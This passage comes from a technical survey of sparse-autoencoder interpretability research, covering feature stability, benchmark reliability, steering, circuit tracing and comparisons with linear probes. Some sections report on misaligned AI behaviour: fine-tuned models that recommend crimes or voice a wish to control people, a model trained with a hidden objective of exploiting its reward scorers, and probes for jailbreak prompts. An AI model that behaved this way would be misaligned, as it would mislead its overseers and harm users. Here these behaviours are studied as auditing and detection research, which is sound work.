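In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that dictionaries can vary this much even if a true list of features exists. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, with at most $K$ "atomic" features active on any input. They prove that if the data contain enough combinations of these features, no dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. A dictionary with fewer directions than there are atomic features must sometimes use at least $2K$ active latents.

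Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the network has features, so they have to leave some out. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$. The recovery principle states that a good dictionary with $m$ latents contains atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j ,$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. The sum measures how often the atoms beyond the first $m$ occur. It shrinks as the dictionary grows, so larger dictionaries recover more and more atoms, starting with the commonest.

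Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and wants a very small vocabulary. The single word "sidewalktree" would save space, but to describe a tree on its own, the person would need a second word that cancels the sidewalk. A vocabulary of "tree" and "sidewalk" also has two words, but needs only one of them to describe the tree alone.

The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary with 10,000 latents is guaranteed to recover only about the 100 most common atoms, ignoring the constant. The theorem also assumes that the SAE uses the right number of active latents and that training gets close to the lowest possible error, but training may not get that close. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a version of its synthetic test in which some features were much more common than others.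 Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, even with the correct L0 and enough latents for every feature. These were mostly the most common features, as the theory predicts, but a near-optimal dictionary would have recovered far more.

To test the theory on real models, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector. They paired latents one to one and counted a pair as a match if the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The results supported three predictions:

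- Latents in small dictionaries should persist in larger ones. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match in every one of the five larger SAEs.
- SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15% and usually about 1%.
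- Large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features. On labelled word prefixes, cities and species, single latents detected categories best in the SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents, at every level from general to specific.

The third prediction contradicts the usual view that a general latent lost to feature splitting doesn't return. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to nearly all words starting with "a". With 2,048 latents, the best general latent responded to only 24% of words starting with "ab" and 34% of those starting with "ap". With 131,072 latents, one latent again responded to at least 93% of both. But the drop in coverage disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs 128 active latents, as many as the largest had. Too few active latents may therefore be the main cause of splitting here.

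### Can both sides be right?

Peng and colleagues also retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with new seeds:

| Latents | Matched after retraining with a new seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

Agreement between seeds falls steeply as dictionaries grow, and the 30% agreement Paulo and Belrose found at 131,000 latents would continue the trend. Dictionary size could therefore explain much of the apparent conflict, although Peng and colleagues didn't repeat the seed test at that size.

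The matching criterion probably explains less. Peng and colleagues took their threshold of 0.7 from Paulo and Belrose. They paired latents generously, looking for the largest possible number of matches. But when they counted only pairs in which neither latent had another possible match, the overlap between SAEs trained on different data barely changed, ranging from 25% to 57%. Comparing when latents are active, instead of their directions, made more difference, lowering the persistent share of the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE from 73% to 60%.

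The models are harder to rule out as an explanation. Paulo and Belrose studied single-token activations inside language models, which contain whatever information later layers need. An embedding summarises a whole text, so it may have a simpler structure. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test.

The theory explains which latents should be stable. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The unstable latents in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs could also be the rare ones. However, the theory doesn't predict how many latents two runs should share, so neither a 30% nor a 90% overlap would refute it.

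Peng and colleagues' results conflict more sharply with those of Leask and colleagues, who broke latents from large dictionaries down into latents from small ones. Peng and colleagues did the opposite, breaking down a latent in their 4,096-latent SAE into separate latents from the largest SAE, for the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers and other related ideas. Their theory could explain Leask and colleagues' result if the large SAEs had too few active latents. Such an SAE might learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat" as single directions, which would break down into simpler parts. In line with this, the Gemini directions for prefixes such as "ab" and "ap" had a median cosine similarity of 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents, but only 0.008 in the largest one, which also had twice as many active latents. But treating the largest SAE's latents as indivisible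 assumes much of what Peng and colleagues need to show.

### Random networks and partly random SAEs

Two SAEs could find exactly the same features even if those features reflect only the text, not anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Automated description scores didn't separate these networks from trained ones. A random transformer still starts with a different vector for each token, so an SAE can find a latent that responds to a particular word. "Responds to the word *river*" would then be an accurate description of the latent, even though the network hadn't learned anything about rivers.

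Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues instead kept the trained network and restricted what the SAE could learn. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at random values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
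- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They used four kinds of test that other researchers use to show that SAEs work. The first two measured reconstruction error and the accuracy of automated descriptions. In the probing test, they picked the latent that best separated, say, French texts from others, and used it alone as a classifier. In the causal editing test, they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages these two kinds of success.

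These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents, 160 of them active, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.641 |

Automated descriptions scored 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better than a baseline at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, but at probing in only 21 and at causal editing in only 20. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

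Korznikov and colleagues say in summary that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline in the table does so on every test. The frozen decoder comes close to trained SAEs in probing but falls well behind in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because its rule leaves a lot of room for learning. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular feature, so a latent could combine 0.8 of its random direction with 0.6 of a feature's direction and still satisfy the rule. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the feature's part to at most about 0.31. With that limit, variance explained fell to 69%, but the editing score was still 0.681. Learned directions therefore seem to matter less for this score than one would expect.

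On the other two layers, the editing score is not very informative about either kind of SAE. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to move Paris but would leave everything else intact.

A random SAE does much worse than a trained one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, randomised all the weights of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and set its threshold so that about as many latents were active as in the trained version. The random SAE had a description score of 0.69, against 0.79 for the trained SAE, and a causal editing score of 0.29, against 0.70. Its accuracy in probing with five latents was 74%, against 86%. All three tests can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, but someone who saw only the 74% might mistake the random SAE for a mediocre trained one. With thousands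 of latents to choose from, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance.

### What SAEBench measures

Most of these tests come from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard collection of tests for comparing SAEs. It includes reconstruction and sparsity, absorption, and a test of whether latents can remove knowledge from a chat model. Chanin examined six other scores that are supposed to reflect an SAE's overall quality:

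| Score | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Classifies texts using the few latents most closely related to a label, on five datasets |
| sae-probes | Does the same on 113 datasets, with a more carefully tuned classifier |
| Automated interpretation | Has one language model describe a latent and another predict its activity |
| RAVEL | Edits one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without changing others |
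| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removes a misleading cue from a classifier by switching off latents |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Disrupts a classifier for one category without disrupting those for related categories |

For SCR, suppose a classifier learns to recognise doctors from data in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. It can rely on gender, and will then do badly on balanced data. The test switches off the latents most closely associated with gender, usually ten of them. If this raises accuracy on balanced data from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained on balanced data gets 90%, switching them off has closed half of the gap and the score is 0.5.

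TPP uses a separate classifier for each of several professions. The test switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier, such as the one for nurses. If that classifier loses 20 percentage points of accuracy and the others lose five on average, the score is the difference, 0.15.

### Testing the benchmark

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. The last column below shows how far apart two SAEs must be, if each is tested once, before the difference is unlikely to be noise:

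| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, one SAE would need to score almost twice as high as another before a single test could separate them.

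A quality score should also rise as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. When the tests switched off 500 latents, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on. When they switched off the usual ten, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

Researchers more often want to compare small variations on one design. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each. Only seven of the 34 scores differed between versions by clearly more than chance would explain. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL, sae-probes with one latent and sae-probes with five. For several of the remaining scores, a different version did best with each seed. If researchers train each version only once, the one that scores best may just have had a lucky seed.

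None of this shows whether a score measures the right thing, so Chanin also used synthetic activations with 16,384 known features, many arranged in hierarchies. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs and ranked them by how closely their directions matched the true features. He then measured the correlation between this ranking and the benchmark's ranking.

Sparse probing did fairly well, with scores that had correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with SAE quality on tasks involving features the SAEs had room to learn. But it was poor at telling good SAEs apart, because with 16 latents nearly all of them classified single features with over 99% accuracy. The correlation for TPP was about zero at its usual setting. For SCR it was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even with ten latents, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below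 11 of the trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

Synthetic activations contain no text or facts, so he couldn't check automated interpretation or RAVEL this way. He also left out the absorption score, which measures one specific fault.

Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six, but it does not test an SAE's decoder directions. When he shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE, so that latents received one another's directions, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. The scores for sparse probing and automated interpretation hardly changed either, because all three depend only on when latents are active. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE can therefore do very well on sae-probes even if its decoder directions are useless for changing what the model does.

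## Interventions: steering, circuits and model audits

The most direct way to test a decoder direction is to change its latent while the model is running and see what happens to the output. If the output changes, the edit caused the change, but this doesn't show that the model normally produces that output through the same mechanism, which is harder to test.

### Editing one latent

An SAE's reconstruction leaves an error $e$, so an activation is $h = b + Dz + e$, where $D$ is the decoder matrix and $b$ its offset. Suppose a researcher wants to change the code from $z$ to $z'$. Feeding the model the decoder's output for $z'$ also deletes $e$, so the measured effect combines the intended change with the damage from an imperfect reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that keeps the error:

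$$h' = h + D(z' - z).$$

In the earlier worked example, the activation (4, 1) had the code (2, 1.2, 0, 0), and latent 2 had the direction (0.6, 0.8). The two methods give different results, even when the researcher changes nothing:

| Edit | Keeping the error | Using the SAE's output |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the code | (4, 1) | (2.72, 0.96) |
| Switch off latent 2 | (3.28, 0.04) | (2, 0) |

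Steering usually means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation at every token, which leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place. In the 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, Templeton and colleagues also kept the error, but they held the latent at a fixed value, ten times its highest normal activity. Claude 3 Sonnet then claimed to be the bridge, which shows that the latent's direction can affect the output. A list of texts that activate the latent could not have shown this. But the fixed value is far outside the range the model produces on its own, so the demonstration is weak evidence about what the latent does at ordinary strength.

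An edited activation may be one that no text would produce, even if the reconstruction error is kept. Lamsiyah and colleagues list several checks, including random directions of the same length, replacement values that occur naturally, and measurements of unrelated behaviour.

### An edit that uses an idle path

Even a well-controlled edit can give the wrong idea of how a model works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patching, which copies part of the activation from input A into input B. Along a direction $v$ of length one, the patched activation is

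$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v .$$

This changes the output only if A and B differ along $v$ and the later layers respond to movement along $v$. Two unrelated directions can supply these two properties. Let $u$ be a disconnected direction, which distinguishes A from B but has no effect on later layers. Let $w$ be a dormant direction, at right angles to $u$, which could affect the output but has the same value for A and B. Patching along $v = (u + w)/\sqrt2$ then adds

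$$\tfrac12\,(u\cdot h_A - u\cdot h_B)\,w$$

to the part of the activation that later layers can read. The patch turns a difference that the model ignores into a signal on a path that it wasn't using. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the first coordinate was disconnected and the second was dormant.

Real networks have many disconnected directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used gradient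 descent to search for a direction that would make the model prefer "John", both in that MLP and in the residual stream, which does carry the signal.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
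| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction disconnected from the output was removed, which shouldn't happen if the direction is a real route to the output. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect under the same test.

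*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes this analysis. One difficulty is that whether a direction counts as "disconnected" or "dormant" can depend on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes in their toy network swaps which direction looks illusory and which looks real. They respond that doing the same in GPT-2 would require mixing an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

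SAE latents are probably less prone to this failure than directions optimised to change an output. Activations hardly vary along a dormant direction, so including it in an SAE does little to improve reconstruction. But researchers often search thousands of latents for the ones with the largest steering effect, and this can select latents that change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

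### Feature circuits

A stronger test is to predict how several latents affect one another, then check the predictions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for Pythia-70M, using SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. They treated each latent and each SAE's reconstruction error as a node in the model's computation.

For the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", let $m$ measure how much more likely the model makes "are" than "is". A latent's effect is the change in $m$ when it takes its value from the plural input while the model processes the singular one. Testing every latent separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect from a gradient:

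$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{plural}} - a_{\text{singular}}).$$

If a latent rises from 0 to 3 and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. One backward pass gives this estimate for every latent. For better accuracy, they took gradients at ten points between the two values. They kept the nodes with large effects and used a similar calculation for the connections between them.

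Setting every node outside a circuit to its average value shows how much the circuit explains. A faithfulness of 1 means the model's preference for the right verb is as strong as before, and 0 means it is no stronger than with every node averaged. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Destroying the model's performance also required switching off only a few of the circuit's nodes, compared with hundreds of neurons.

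The comparison with neurons makes the SAEs look better than they are, because a single error node contains a whole vector of unexplained activity. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail is also far from complete: its 86 nodes had a faithfulness of 0.21. It covers sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". One group of latents detects whether the subject is singular and promotes matching verbs, and another carries this information past the end of the clause.

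Even so, latents from such circuits can be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, it identified the profession only 62% of the time. A person then read the descriptions of the latents it relied on and switched off those related to gender, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. Switching off neurons instead raised it to only 75.5%. Retraining the classifier after removing the latents brought accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as training on balanced data. The SAE let someone find and remove the gender cue without any balanced examples.

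### Attribution graphs

Feature circuits describe a task across many examples. An attribution graph describes how a model produces one token in one text. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build these graphs with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and help predict the outputs of many MLPs:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder, and add back its errors for this text. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The output now matches the original model's exactly.
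2. Calculate how much each latent adds to the pre-activation of every later latent.
3. Remove nodes and connections with little influence on the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes.
4. Group latents that play the same role, by hand.
5. Change some of the groups in the original model and check whether later latents and the output respond as the graph predicts.

For example, an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents were active on "Digital", each for a different form or context of the word. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them because only the initial D mattered here. This group activated latents that promote a D in the right position, and the groups for "Analytics" and "Group" did the same for A and G. These paths all led to latents that promote "DAG". Other latents indicated that the text was in the middle of an acronym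 starting with N. When the researchers reversed the activity of the "Digital" or "Analytics" group, the latents that promote "DA" weakened, as expected from the graph.

For another acronym, they measured how much of the computation graphs of different sizes captured. A graph with 55 nodes had a completeness score of 0.70, meaning about 70% of the input to its important nodes came from latents or tokens in the graph. The rest came from transcoder errors and nodes they had removed. With 236 nodes, the score was 0.87. A stricter score counts only paths that run from the text to the output without passing through an error. On a representative graph, the completeness score was 0.80 and the stricter score was 0.61.

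These scores describe the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues correct its errors for each text. Without that correction, the replacement model with the largest transcoder gave the same next token as the original model on 50% of a set of moderately difficult texts. The two models can also produce the same output through different mechanisms. When the researchers made the same small change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged more in later layers.

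The graphs also don't explain why attention moves information from one token to another. "National" had little influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

The most convincing tests replace an intermediate step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and a more direct shortcut. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents, found using a similar text about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".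 It's hard to explain this as an arbitrary push towards one word, because the edit changed the state and the model supplied the capital.

Lindsey and colleagues chose this example because their method worked on it, and they estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they try. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for building the graphs on open models, so other groups can now try the method themselves.

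### Finding what training changed

SAEs can also help researchers investigate a whole model, especially when they can compare it with an earlier version. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice about cars, can make it recommend crimes or express a wish to control people in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE to study this surprising failure.

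Wang and colleagues ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million latents by how much their activity rose. They steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned such characters during pretraining and that training on bad answers strengthens them.

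The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues report that they made faster progress with the SAE than with simpler ways of finding directions. Other researchers have found directions that control this kind of misalignment without SAEs, but the SAE also provided a short list of candidates with readable examples, which suggested an explanation. The written reasoning of some misaligned reasoning models supported that explanation, since it included references to adopting a "bad boy" persona.

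In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. Steering with one latent made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. For each model, they selected about 30 latents whose descriptions seemed relevant, and a fifth of these could cause misalignment. They also steered three of the models with random latents from the same pool, which almost never caused misalignment.

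Their results complicate the explanation. The increase in a latent's activity during fine-tuning didn't predict how well it steered the model, and some of the latents most effective at causing misalignment failed to reverse it. They also retrieved human-written web documents that strongly activated the relevant latents, many of them about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on them did. The latents therefore don't fully explain which training data cause misalignment.

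SAE comparisons can also show that an improvement is smaller than it looks. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations from a small Qwen model at 13 stages of reinforcement learning on maths. The latents that grew the most were related to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Adding their directions to the original model raised its score from 5% to 19%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. But this score only counted answers in a particular format, and accuracy changed much less when Du and colleagues ignored the format. Longer training did improve the reasoning itself.

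In all of these studies, the researchers knew what behaviour they were looking for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy because of this and because they could compare models before and after a short period of fine-tuning. In a harder test in 2025, Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score answers during training, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so the result doesn't isolate what the SAEs added. The fourth team had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data.

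### Fifteen dictionaries for one astronomy model

The choice of SAE can matter as much as the choice of latent. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, tested this on AION-1, a model trained on data from five sky surveys. Along with an image, AION-1 can take a map that marks where the survey's software detected objects. Moving the map by 25 pixels without altering the image typically changed the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79%.

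Kendiukhov looked for a direction that would undo this error when added to the model's activations. He trained 15 BatchTopK SAEs with different widths, sparsity levels and seeds. From each, he built a steering direction out of the latents that were much more active with the correct map than with the displaced one. The simplest alternative was the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation with the displaced map from the average with the correct map. Another used principal component analysis (PCA). He gave every direction the same length and measured how much of the lost brightness it restored:

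| Source of the direction | Brightness restored |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| 15 SAEs | 26.0% to 74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference in means | 64.3% |
| PCA | 68.1% to 73.4% |

Every SAE did better than the random direction, but 13 of the 15 did worse than the difference in means. This test favours the simpler method, because the researcher already knew which two conditions to compare. It also covers only one behaviour of one model.

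Reconstruction quality didn't predict which SAEs would steer well. The SAE with the most accurate reconstruction left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and restored 53.5% of the brightness. The SAE that steered best left 6.7% unexplained, and only about a tenth of its latents were alive. Three SAEs with the same width and sparsity but different seeds restored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5% of the brightness, a spread larger than the gap between the median SAE and the difference in means.

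## Comparisons with simpler methods on set tasks

In many practical tasks, as in Kendiukhov's astronomy test, someone already knows what to detect in a text, or what to make a model do, and has examples of it. In larger tests on such tasks, simpler methods have mostly done better than SAEs too. Defenders of SAEs reply that the method is for finding things nobody thought to look for, which these tests don't measure.

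### Detecting a known property

An ordinary linear probe learns one weight for each coordinate of an activation, so in a large model it has thousands of weights. An SAE probe learns weights for only a few latents. It has no extra information, since the SAE computes the latents from the same activation, but it could still do better when examples are scarce or unreliable. If one latent stands for basketball players, a classifier may need only a few examples to find it, whereas a probe with thousands of weights might fit chance patterns in the data.

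Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They took the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five methods that used the original activations directly, namely logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

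With many SAE probes to choose from, one will probably do well on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated choosing a method before seeing the test results. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data, first from the five standard methods and then from a longer list that includes SAE probes. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.91 in the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89. Adding the SAE probe to the list then lowers the test AUC of the chosen method by 0.02.

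With plenty of balanced data, the method chosen from the longer list was an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the training labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score in any of these settings.

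SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. One of the eight tasks that tested this was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent detected it with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge latent worked across languages, but a latent's English description doesn't guarantee that it will work in other languages.

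### The effect of stronger baselines

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes trained on the original activations. The SAE probes used each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text, and the other probes used each coordinate's highest value. Taking the highest value works poorly for the original activations because single coordinates of the residual stream needn't mean anything.

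Kantamneni and colleagues built a better competitor that also reads the whole text. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, their attention probe computes

$$\sum_t \text{softmax}_t(h_t\cdot q)\,(h_t\cdot v).$$

The learned vector $v$ reads the property at each token, and $q$ determines how much each token counts. They tried whole-text probes on 60 of the tasks and measured how often SAE probes won:

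| SAE probe | Competing methods | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token or attention probe | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain in the second row came from giving only the SAE access to the whole text. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that Gallifant and colleagues' more favourable study of SAE classifiers also used last-token baselines. They warn against attributing the whole disagreement to this, since the studies differed in other ways too.

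Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could also detect two dataset flaws whose discovery had seemed to require an SAE. In the first case, an SAE latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset labelled as correct. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. In the second case, a latent distinguished human from ChatGPT text mainly by responding to full stops, which revealed that the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with one. On the mislabelled grammar sentences, however, the single latent was much more accurate than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

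Across eight SAE designs, from the early ReLU version to Matryoshka, newer ones performed slightly better in probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the new results as "substantially more negative" than those the same researchers had posted a few months earlier.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar failure on a safety task in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They kept some kinds of jailbreak out of the training data to test whether a detector would work on attacks it hadn't seen. They expected a probe on a few good latents to be less likely to rely on superficial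 cues. But ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and SAE probes did worse.

The team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research lower priority "for the moment". Neel Nanda, a co-author of both this report and the 113-task study, told the interpretability researcher Sam Marks that the decision rested on more than this one experiment. He said that other applications had also failed, including attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge, that problems such as absorption kept appearing, and that most of the successes seemed contrived or concerned discovery.

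The team kept working on SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, with several of the same authors. In the same month, Smith and Nanda co-authored a toolkit that uses SAEs to explore collections of text. Both projects fit the view that SAEs are useful for exploration, but they aren't evidence that SAEs have caught up with linear probes at detecting harmful intent.

### Steering towards a chosen concept

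*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), is the standard comparison for steering. They tested whether a method could make Gemma 2 include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary requests. They used 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in the 2B model and two in the 9B model. A language model gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, and a fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept scores 0.

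They also tested how well most of the methods could detect the same concepts. The supervised methods learned from up to 144 AI-written examples per concept, half of which contained it. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
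| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. It came much closer to fine-tuning than the other directions did. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that detects a concept well may still be poor for steering.

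Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection, though only to about the level of a classifier that counts words (0.914). It didn't improve steering, but two weaknesses in the steering test could have hurt the SAEs. First, the concepts came from automated descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, so a latent with a wrong description was judged on a concept it didn't represent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this explains at least part of the poor result. Second, for the 2B model, they steered the chat version with SAEs trained on the base model.

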